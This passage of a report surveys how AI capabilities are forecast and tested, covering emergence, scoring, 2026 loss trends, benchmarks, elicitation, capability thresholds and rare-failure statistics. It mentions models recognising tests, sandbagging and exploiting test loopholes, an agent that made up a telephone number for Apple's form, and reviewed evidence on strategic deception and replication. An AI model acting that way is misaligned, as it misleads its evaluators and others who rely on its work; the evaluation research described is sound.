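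Ganguli and colleagues took the defendants' details from ProPublica's Florida records. They took the prompts from an earlier experiment, in which people with little or no experience of criminal justice had been about as inaccurate and biased as COMPAS. Each prompt gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge and criminal record, followed by the question "Do you think this person will commit another crime within 2 years?" A second version added the defendant's race. Before each question, the researchers included 50 randomly chosen cases with the correct answers, less than 1% of the data. They then compared the probabilities that each model assigned to "Yes" and "No" as the next word.

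Larger models were more accurate but also more biased. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time with either version of the prompt, nearly as often as COMPAS. To measure bias, Ganguli and colleagues divided the false-positive rate for Black defendants by the rate for white defendants. The false-positive rate is the percentage of non-reoffenders that the model wrongly predicted would reoffend. A ratio of 1 would mean equal treatment on this measure.

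| System | Accuracy | Ratio of false-positive rates, Black to white |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 66% | 1.92 |
| Largest language model, race left out of the prompt | 63% | 1.5 |
| Largest language model, race included | 63% | 2.21 |

The ratio began to rise at about 12 billion parameters, so tests on smaller models would have missed it. The ratio can be higher without more people being wrongly labelled. With race in the prompt, the largest model had false-positive rates of 30% for Black defendants and 12.6% for white defendants, both lower than COMPAS's. Those two rates give a ratio of about 2.4, slightly higher than the published 2.21. Ganguli and colleagues thought the model had probably picked up bias from both the 50 examples and its original training text.

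They gave several reasons for caution. No system can satisfy every measure of fairness at once. On another measure, which compares overall accuracy for Black and white defendants, they found no clear trend with model size. Crime records contain errors and biases, and a data set cannot show what would happen in a court. It is also hard to make a precise comparison with a proprietary product such as COMPAS.

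The experiment is better evidence that a general model can acquire an unplanned ability than of how such a model would treat real defendants. Unlike GPT-3's accuracy at addition, the accuracy here did not jump suddenly from near zero. Once someone had thought of the task, researchers could have tested a series of models and followed the trend. Thinking of the task was harder, because no developer had intended it.

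Ganguli and colleagues also measured toxicity, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language. They took 1,000 openings of real internet text, half of them toxic, and had models of different sizes write 25 continuations of each. An automatic detector scored every continuation from 0 to 1. After adjusting for the toxicity of the opening, they found that the average score rose smoothly with model size. The developers of Gopher saw a similar trend in their models. However, people might not notice differences this small, and such detectors can be biased when scoring text about minority groups.

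A smooth rise in abusive output makes this harm easier to forecast than a sudden rise would. It also means that a falling loss is no evidence that a model is becoming safer, because a model that predicts internet text better will, without further training, also be better at continuing the abusive parts.

### How much of a jump comes from the scoring

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Many tests give no credit for a partly correct answer, so a model that improves steadily may appear to make no progress for a long time and then improve suddenly.

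Suppose a test asks for a four-digit number and accepts only an exact match. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁴. The table shows the result for four hypothetical models, each larger than the last.

| Accuracy on each digit | Exact-match score |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 0.70 | 0.24 |
| 0.90 | 0.66 |
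| 0.95 | 0.81 |

The first model gets half the digits right, but a researcher who saw only its score of 6% might conclude that it could not do the task. Between the second and third models, accuracy on each digit rises by 0.2 and the score rises by 0.42. Longer answers exaggerate the effect. With twenty digits, the four models would score about 0.000001, 0.0008, 0.12 and 0.36, so the first two would very likely score zero on a test with a hundred questions.

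The same calculation, run backwards, gives an estimate of per-digit accuracy from GPT-3's addition scores. If every answer had three digits and errors were independent, the 13-billion-parameter model's score of 8% would mean it got about 43% of digits right, and the full model's 80% would mean about 93%. The improvement is still large, but the smaller model was already much better than its score suggested.

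Wei and colleagues anticipated part of this argument in 2022. They acknowledged that exact-match scoring could hide gradual progress, and on six emergent tasks they also measured the models' prediction error on the correct answers. The error fell even among small models whose scores remained close to chance, so those models were improving in a way the scores did not show.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" calls scoring an incomplete explanation for emergence, because many of the emergent tasks involve choosing between fixed options, so the answers have no separate digits to get right. The measurements on the six tasks also did not show the model size at which a score would start to rise.

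Multiple-choice scoring also hides some progress, but in a different way. An answer usually counts as right if the model gives the correct option a higher probability than any other. If the correct option gets 0.3 and the three wrong options get 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2, the answer counts as right, but if the wrong options get 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, it counts as wrong. To forecast the score, a researcher has to predict both the probability of the correct option and how the model will divide the rest among the wrong ones, but a scaling law for loss covers only the correct text.

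The disagreement is partly about which measurement should count as "ability". Accuracy on each digit may be better for studying how models learn, because it shows progress as it happens. People worried about harm often need to look at exact matches instead, since a program for breaking into a bank's computers may be useless if a single line is wrong. Even if a change in scoring turns a sudden rise into a gradual one, the program still starts to work at a particular point, and the bank needs to know when that will happen.

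Schaeffer and colleagues' argument does suggest a way to forecast harmful capabilities. If the steps of a harmful task are known, testers can measure success at each step in small models, extend that trend, and calculate when the whole task will become feasible. But small errors in the per-step forecast produce large errors in the overall one. For a task with twenty steps, a forecast of 95% success per step gives an overall success rate of 36%, while an actual rate of 97% gives 54%. Multiplying the rates also assumes that the steps are independent, which real steps rarely are, and an agent that notices and corrects its mistakes can do much better than the calculation suggests.

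The method also requires someone to choose the task in advance and know what a correct answer looks like. Nobody can do this for a harmful use that no one has thought of, whichever side is right about emergence.

### Forecasting test scores

Later researchers have tried to forecast test scores directly. Training a series of models is expensive, so in 2024 Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto built scaling laws from about 100 existing public models. Developers differ in how efficiently they turn computing power into performance, so their models are difficult to put on one curve. Ruan and colleagues found that a single general law could account for these differences.

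*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of forecasting how well agents will perform. Some methods predict a benchmark score directly from a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. Others first predict a general measure of ability, then use it to predict the score. One such measure summarises results across many benchmarks in a single number. Another is an Elo rating, a system borrowed from chess, which ranks models by how often people prefer their answers to those of other models. Pimpale and colleagues tested the methods by making forecasts from older data and checking them against later results, a technique called backtesting.

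Backtesting is a fair test as long as the future resembles the past. These forecasts have worked better for some benchmarks than for others, partly because some scores fluctuate during training. Changes in how developers build models are a larger problem.

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability. Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to each measure and compared how well they predicted data that had not been used for fitting. The acceleration was caused by the arrival of reasoning models, which produce intermediate reasoning before they answer. A straight line drawn through earlier results on those three measures would have underestimated the models that followed.

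### Prediction error and capability in 2026

In November 2026, prediction error became the subject of a public debate about how fast AI was advancing. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that AI companies should use prediction error to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Pachocki published OpenAI's measurements of log-perplexity, another name for the loss. The measurements covered 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out collection of the company's code.

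According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the three models typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

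Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and less than one at the later rate.

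If size grows steadily, a scaling law predicts the opposite, because each tenfold increase reduces the loss by less than the one before. Something else must have changed, such as the training method, the data or how quickly OpenAI added computing power.

Thirteen models is a small sample for estimating two trends, and the exact speed-up depends on how the lines are drawn. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, reports that METR later gave a range of about four to ten times. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a blog post, mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected its measurements for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. If tokens get longer or shorter, the average error per token can change even when prediction does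 not improve. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the graph might be an artefact of measurement. The blog post expresses doubt about this but notes that OpenAI had only a small amount of held-out data.

In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) accepted the data but proposed an ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, then may have solved the problem in early 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The steep fall in loss would then reflect OpenAI catching up, and need not continue. Figures from Anthropic fit this explanation fairly well. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, and that part of the contrast may come from OpenAI's unusually flat record before 2026. The two companies used different test data,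 so their losses are not directly comparable.

Even an accurate forecast of loss would have missed much of the growth in capability. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the models became far more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that loss can forecast a model's strength at the end of pretraining but does not depend on this later stage, when models learn skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code.

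Loss can also fall suddenly without a matching jump in capability. According to Techkoll, two broad capability indexes, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, show no change of pace to match the sudden fall in OpenAI's loss. Researchers at METR offered a hypothesis in December 2026. Models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning, and getting better at this can raise test scores while the loss hardly changes. If OpenAI's earlier gains came mainly from better use of output and its recent gains mainly from better prediction, capability could have risen steadily throughout.

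According to overfeed.news, Pachocki also wrote in his post that OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70. At the rate Cotra and Denain calculated for 2026, falling from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months. It is much less clear what those capabilities would be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning about the dangers of AI, said in a comment reproduced on Don't Worry About the Vase that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

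This matters for a proposal that Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses in response to Pachocki. Companies would agree not to train models below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Such a limit would restrict pretraining, but companies could still improve their models in other ways. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how fast models improve without lower loss, using reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same loss, capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best of these models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies' private models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, the limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

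## Capability tests: what a score does and does not establish

A developer who wants to know what a finished model can do has to test it on tasks, usually with a benchmark, because its loss is a poor guide. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) ran 30 models through the same tests and found that loss on a large text collection predicted accuracy badly across different families of model. A high benchmark score shows that a model can do at least something, provided the benchmark measures what its name suggests, but a low score shows much less than people tend to assume.

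### How a benchmark is made and scored

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) breaks a test down into the decisions behind it. The tester picks a capability, turns it into a task with a set question and answer format, collects test items, and sets the conditions for running the model. The tester also needs a criterion for a good answer and a metric, a formula that turns judgements into a number.

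In one anatomy question from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, the model has to pick the term for the body's ability to maintain its normal state. The options are anabolism, catabolism, tolerance and homeostasis, and the answer key marks homeostasis as correct. A language model only continues text, so the tester puts the question into a template. In one template that Liang and colleagues used, five solved questions precede the new question and its lettered options. The model then produces a single token, which earns 1 point if it is the letter D and 0 otherwise. The score is the average over all questions.

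Another template presents each option to the model separately and takes the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. The choice of template can matter more than the choice of model. HellaSwag is a benchmark that tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a passage. OPT, a Meta model with 175 billion parameters, scored 79.1% on it with the options presented separately. With the options presented together, as in a school exam, it scored 30.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Liang and colleagues also found that different models did best with different templates, so no single template is fair to all of them.

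Testers can check a program automatically, but a free-text answer such as an essay needs a human marker or a second model. Carro and colleagues advise against using a marker from the same family as the model under test, because models tend to prefer output like their own. They also warn against confusing the criterion, which is the quality being judged, with the metric used to measure it. Liang and colleagues had this problem with news summaries, where automatic scores largely missed differences in quality that the researchers had observed.

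If a model gets 80 of 100 randomly sampled questions right, its accuracy on all such questions is probably between about 72% and 88%. With 1,000 questions and the same 80% score, the range narrows to between 77.5% and 82.5%. This margin accounts only for which questions were sampled, not for the choice of template, which moved OPT's score by 49 points.

### HELM and its empty cells

Before HELM, a project by Liang and colleagues, developers mostly chose their own tests, and some prominent models had no tests in common. The HELM team first listed what someone might want to know about a language model, then chose from that list what it could feasibly measure.

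The result was a grid. Its rows were 16 core scenarios, each a combination of a task, a kind of text and a language, such as answering questions about English news stories. Its columns were seven metrics:

- accuracy
- calibration, or whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right
- robustness, or accuracy after changes such as typing errors
- fairness, which includes accuracy after a change of dialect
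- bias
- toxicity
- efficiency

The team filled 98 of the 112 cells and added 26 narrower scenarios on topics such as reasoning, copyright and disinformation. Earlier work had tested the average model on 17.9% of the core scenarios, and HELM raised this to 96%. The project took 17.4 million queries, $38,001 in fees for commercial models and about 19,500 hours of processor time for the open ones.

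The additional metrics exposed weaknesses that accuracy alone would have hidden. A model from Microsoft and NVIDIA answered questions about stories with 72.6% accuracy, the third best result, but fell to 38.9% when the team made small changes to the text. Testing additional tasks also exposed a weakness that nobody could have inferred from the neighbouring results. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was the most accurate model overall, yet it scored 40.8% on deciding which papers belong in a systematic review, a task on which several other models scored 97.5%.

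Liang and colleagues devoted a chapter to what HELM left out. HELM covered only English. It had no medical, financial, educational or customer-service text, and it could not compare results by users' age or social class. It did not test whether models could plan or whether they could help with spam and other fraud. No scenario involved writing advertising copy, though businesses were already selling language models for that use. The team had no access to several leading models at Google and DeepMind, and could not test models whose existence companies had not disclosed.

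The team knew about these gaps, but a grid can reveal an empty cell only if somebody has thought of its row and column. Even a full grid would therefore have given only lower bounds on particular abilities, with no limit on the abilities it didn't cover.

### Raising a score without a new model

HELM gave every model the same simple prompts to make the comparison fairer, but Liang and colleagues expected more sophisticated prompts to produce better results. A low HELM score is therefore not evidence of a limit on what a model can do. A failure supports an upper bound only if the model still fails when testers use the methods and resources available to the people they are worried about.

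Improving the prompt is the easiest way to raise a model's score. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) compares three generations of OpenAI models on 100 problems. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised their scores from 86% to 91%, from 88% to 93% and from 97% to 99%. A more elaborate prompt with added constraints raised the two older models to 93% and 97%, but didn't help the newest. A difference of two problems in 100 could be luck, but a tester who reuses the prompt that worked best on an older model may still underestimate a newer one.

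Further training is another way to bring out a model's ability, and it can fail. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 72 records of research by two top performers so that it would generate similar records. They then gave the generated records to the original GPT-4o and tried several ways of prompting it for an overall judgement, but it did no better than when they questioned it directly. The experiment cannot show whether GPT-4o had no more ability to bring out or the 72 records were the wrong training data.

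Extra attempts help whenever someone can recognise a correct answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds 10% of the time will succeed at least once in 20 attempts with a probability of 88%.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute measured how much extra attempts and computation raise scores. They tested six models that Anthropic and OpenAI had released between May 2025 and March 2026. They raised the token budget, which limits how much text a model can read and write during a task. When a model's working text grew too long, a summary replaced the earlier part. Models could submit up to 999 answers, and each task had ten separate runs. In half of the runs the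 software reported whether each answer was right, and in the other half it only confirmed receipt. The table gives average gains in percentage points, except for the budget gain on HealthBench, which is in that benchmark's own points.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | New budget (tokens) | Gain from larger budget | Gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
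| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two gains overlap because extra answers use up tokens, so they cannot be added. The FrontierMath gain of 11.7 points is based on only 12 problems and amounts to less than one and a half of them. McFadyen and colleagues also gave credit if any of a model's answers was correct. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the results on most benchmarks. The larger gains therefore apply to users who can check answers, such as a programmer with automatic tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points when the model was told whether it was right and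 9.3 when it was not.

The HealthBench results show how a tester could mistake a plateau in scores for the limit of what a model can do. Giving the models hundreds of times more tokens improved their scores almost not at all, but when the models could revise their answers, many more answers passed the researchers' pass mark.

The models could run programs on the mathematics and software tasks but had no tools for the expert questions or the medical conversations, so their scores on the last two are not an upper limit on what the same models could do with a search engine.

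On 71 hacking exercises in the institute's cybersecurity tests, all ten models were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens. Newer models also tended to gain more from large token budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget will understate the abilities of each generation by more than the last. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing a curve of performance against computation instead of a single score. Such a curve can support a modest upper bound on what a model can do with the methods tested and a given amount of computation. The low end of the curve helps estimate what amateurs could do with the model, and the high end what well-funded groups could do.

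A larger budget does not solve the problem of models recognising tests. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. A model that recognises a dangerous-capability test might perform below its ability, which is called sandbagging. The possibility of sandbagging weakens the evidence from failures far more than the evidence from successes, because a model cannot pretend to solve a problem when testers check the solution. It can still exploit a loophole in the checking, so testers also have to look at how it reached the answer.

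### What the number stands for

High scores raise a different problem, construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that a score is evidence of a capability only given some theory of what being capable means, and that most testers don't state theirs. A single question in a "reasoning" benchmark may mix recall, language skills and several kinds of inference.

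Jo and Wilson's simplest example is the question 3 + 4 − 1, which requires both addition and subtraction. They analyse it with a cognitive diagnostic model, a method from educational testing. A test-taker who has both skills answers correctly with probability 1 − s, where s is the chance of a slip. A test-taker who lacks one or both skills answers correctly with probability g, the chance of a lucky guess.

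Suppose g is 10%, and an AI model that adds perfectly but cannot subtract answers a hundred such questions. It will get about ten right. A report of "10% at arithmetic" would be accurate as an average but badly wrong about addition. Questions that need only addition would reveal the error, but a tester won't think to write them without suspecting that addition and subtraction are separate skills.

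Most benchmarks report average accuracy, which treats every question as equally informative. Item response theory, which underlies many adaptive exams for people, instead estimates an ability θ from the formula

P(correct) = σ(aθ − b)

Here b is the question's difficulty, a measures how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones, and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. With a = 1 and θ = 1, the chance of a correct answer is 73% when b = 0 and 27% when b = 2. Two models with equal accuracy can get different ability estimates if the questions they miss have different values of a.

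Jo and Wilson applied four such theories to seven open models on eight tasks. Average accuracy and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order, but conclusions about particular skills were less stable. Under one theory, mistakes in recommending films counted against a model's social reasoning. Another theory added world knowledge as a skill and attributed some of these mistakes to it, which markedly raised the estimates of social reasoning even though the models' answers were the same.

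All of these theories came from the study of people, and they treat mistakes as random, so that they average out over many questions. A language model's mistakes can depend systematically on wording and format, as OPT's did. Benchmarks usually contain one wording of each question, and the same few people often write them, so adding more questions in the same style does not remove the error. Jo and Wilson propose that testers publish a card stating what a higher score means, which skills the questions require, which sources of variation they controlled, and whether another theory would change the result.

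Jo and Wilson accept that an engineer might use a quick average to compare two versions of a product, or might care only about success in real use. But they argue that when people reuse a score to make claims about progress or safety, those claims rest on the score's hidden assumptions. The rankings hardly changed in their own results, which gives some support to using a quick average for comparisons. But a ranking is little help to someone who needs to know whether a model has one particular dangerous skill.

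### Open-world evaluations

Even a well-founded theory cannot make up for tasks that omit what makes real work difficult. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) explains why benchmarks can both overstate and understate ability. They overstate it because they leave out unclear instructions and unpredictable surroundings, because test questions leak into training data, and because a task precise enough for automatic marking is also precise enough for developers to train on. They understate it when an agent fails for an incidental reason, such as a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Long tasks also cost too much to repeat hundreds of times. Anthropic spent about $20,000 having a team of agents build a compiler, a program that translates code into a form that a computer can run.

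Kapoor and colleagues recommend adding open-world evaluations, in which an agent attempts one or a few long tasks in real conditions. People may step in when an obstacle is unrelated to the ability under test, and researchers read records of the agent's actions instead of relying on a score.

In their first experiment, the researchers asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were more interested in the paperwork than the programming, including security certificates, a privacy policy and Apple's review forms. The agent had its own virtual computer and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. The researchers made two practice runs that stopped before submission. They told the agent it was being evaluated, reasoning that a success would demonstrate the ability whether or not the agent knew.

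The agent wrote a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes. Apple approved the app ten days later. People intervened five times, and Kapoor and colleagues attributed four of these interventions to Apple's rules or a software crash. The fifth time, the agent had lost track of login details it already had. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 was spent on building and submitting the app and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had replied.

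A pass mark would have left out much of what happened. The agent made up a telephone number for Apple's form instead of asking for help. It also started delegating the status checks without being told to, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. The finished app had a sound switch that did nothing, and Apple's reviewers approved the app.

Kapoor and colleagues describe such tests as a way to find the "upper bound" of what agents can achieve, by which they mean the best case. A success is evidence of a lower bound, because it shows that the agent can do at least that much. It is weak evidence of reliability, since one success in one attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 5%. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that such tests are hard to repeat, cannot be used to rank models, and make it hard to separate the agent's work from the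 helpers'. For an early warning, it may be enough to show that a task is feasible. They told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing it, because anyone who could do this once could soon flood the store with automated submissions.

### Grading the evidence on loss of control

Construct validity matters most where the ability is hard to define. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could leave developers unable to predict or steer an AI system. The properties included strategic deception, autonomous replication and situational awareness (a model's ability to know and use facts about itself and its circumstances). Some studies covered several properties, so there were 25 ratings in all.

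Three of the researchers independently graded each rating as reasonable, cautionary or insufficient on three kinds of validity, and the majority decided. For construct validity, they asked whether the study defined the property clearly, whether its results agreed with other measures of the same property, and whether it might be measuring something else. For content validity, they asked whether the test covered the whole property. For external validity, they asked whether the findings would hold outside the experiment, and included a question about elicitation. They classed the evidence as speculative if it was insufficient on any count, and otherwise put it in the highest class if it was reasonable on at least two.

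| Judgement of the evidence | Ratings |
|---|---|
| Highly plausible | 0 |
| Weakly plausible | 16 |
| Speculative | 4 |
| Weakly implausible | 4 |
| Highly implausible | 1 |

Only one rating in 25 reached the highest class in either direction. On construct validity alone, 7 were reasonable, 15 cautionary and 3 insufficient. No study was rated "reasonable" for external validity. "Weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence and does not mean the danger is unlikely.

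Some capability tests, such as those for situational awareness, may measure something other than the intended capability. A model that identifies a passage as part of a test may have worked this out from its circumstances, or it may have seen the public benchmark during training. Uuk and colleagues judged that one such study, by Needham and colleagues, had insufficient construct validity. In another, by Laine and colleagues, scores correlated somewhat with MMLU scores, so the test may partly have measured general ability.

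The only rating in the highest class went to work by Phuong and colleagues, in which models failed tests of situational awareness. Such a failure shows inability only if the testers tried hard enough to draw the ability out, and the work's external validity was rated only cautionary. The review also covered systems available up to mid-2025. The finding cannot be an upper bound for current models, given what Bengio and colleagues reported a few months later about models recognising tests.

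The grades are judgements, and Uuk and colleagues checked how much their conclusions depended on them. With stricter grading, the evidence for five of the eight properties fell from weakly plausible to speculative. More lenient grading raised agency and strategic deception to highly plausible and reversed the verdict on situational awareness. The team also favoured influential studies, which probably gave them more striking positive results than a random selection would have.

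### Capability thresholds

Developers use test results to decide how to release a model. Many have committed in advance to stronger safeguards if a model reaches a specified level of ability, called a capability threshold. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated frameworks for managing risks from their models in 2025.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with known kinds of weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. According to *do ai biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the company judged that its model Claude Mythos 5 had reached the lower threshold but not the higher. In November 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one either.

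A finding that a model has not crossed a capability threshold is a claim about the most the model can do, so it is only as reliable as the testers' attempts to draw out the model's full ability. It also applies only to the model tested and the methods used at the time. If ability at a task can rise abruptly from one model to the next, a correct finding about the current model does little to predict what its successor can do.

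The LessWrong post identifies a further problem with all-or-nothing thresholds. If a model can do most of what a dangerous project requires but fails at one step, that failure is a reason to declare the threshold uncrossed. The post proposes intermediate warning levels, with triggers that companies would set before seeing any results. Partial success would then lead to stronger precautions unless the company could justify doing without them. The post concedes that someone would still have to judge whether a model had reached each level.

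Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added extra safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies did this without having shown that a novice would succeed, which would take a trial with people.

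## Statistical forecasts of rare failures

A company that adds safeguards to a model needs to know how often they will fail. If they fail on one query in a million, a test of a few thousand queries will probably find no failures, but they will fail about a thousand times a day in a model that answers a billion queries daily. Researchers can calculate which failure rates a test with no failures rules out. With stronger assumptions, they can also forecast failures that no test has yet produced.

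### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a tester sends a model 1,000 queries and gets no harmful answers. If each query independently has a probability p of producing a harmful answer, the chance of a clean result is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

After n independent trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate p is the value at which the chance of seeing no failures, (1 − p)ⁿ, is 5%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication with a procedure.

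If a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 0.3%, which still permits three million failures in a billion uses. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take about three billion tests without a failure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) states this limit as a theorem: below a certain harm rate, passing a test of any feasible size is not informative evidence of safety. For example, a model that fails once in a million queries will pass a test of 10,000 queries about 99% of the time, so a pass hardly distinguishes it from a model that never fails.

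The expected number of failures is the number of queries multiplied by the failure probability, so small differences in failure rate matter when a model handles many queries. According to *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), models with similar benchmark scores can differ by a factor of ten or more in expected failures.

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent. Asking ten questions in a hundred wordings each gives much less information than asking a thousand unrelated questions. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero and near-zero results published by AI developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and a report on Google's Gemini allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on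 difficulty. These counts cannot simply be used as n in the formula. A published "0%" may also be rounded, and it gives no bound without the number of trials.

Like any estimate from a sample, the rule also assumes that the test queries resemble the ones the model will receive in use.

### Measuring how close a model comes to failing

A test that finds no harmful answers doesn't distinguish queries that nearly produced one from queries that never would. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use this difference. Chat models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next. The elicitation probability of a query is the probability that an answer to it shows the behaviour in question. ("Elicitation" has a different meaning in capability testing.) A query with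 an elicitation probability of 1% gets a harmful answer about once in 100 attempts.

Jones and colleagues use these probabilities to define three measures of risk for a model that will receive n queries:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
- Behaviour frequency is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
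- Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one harmful answer if the model answers each query once.

If the queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the aggregate risk is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Aggregate risk can be high even when worst-query risk is low. If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the worst-query risk is 0.001%, but the aggregate risk is 63%.

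### Extending the tail

All three measures depend heavily on the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. A developer with 1,000 test queries can estimate the probability that the top query in 1,000 reaches, but not the top query in 100,000. Jones and colleagues therefore extrapolate. They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A probability has to lie between 0 and 1, while the score can be any number, and it rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, shows that under fairly general conditions the largest values in big samples follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution. If S(ψ) is the fraction of queries that score above ψ, this assumption implies that for high scores

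log S(ψ) = aψ + b

This is a straight line with a negative slope a. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. If Q is the score that one query in n exceeds, then S(Q) = 1/n, so

log(1/n) = aQ + b

Q = −(log n + b)/a

The final formula in the paper reverses the sign of b. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the correct sign.

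Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. If the scores follow a straight line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries adds the same amount to the score and so multiplies −log p by the same factor. Here −log₁₀ p falls from 6 to 4, so each tenfold increase reduces it by a third.

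| Number of queries | −log₁₀ p | Elicitation probability of the top query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1.7% |

A developer who took one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly see no failure. Yet the forecast is that a set of 100,000 queries would include one that gets a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts. The sign printed in the paper would make the last forecast 99.6%.

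The forecast is a typical value for the worst query, not an upper bound. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that in a large deployment the actual worst query exceeds Q about 63% of the time, even if the line is exactly right.

### How accurate the forecasts were

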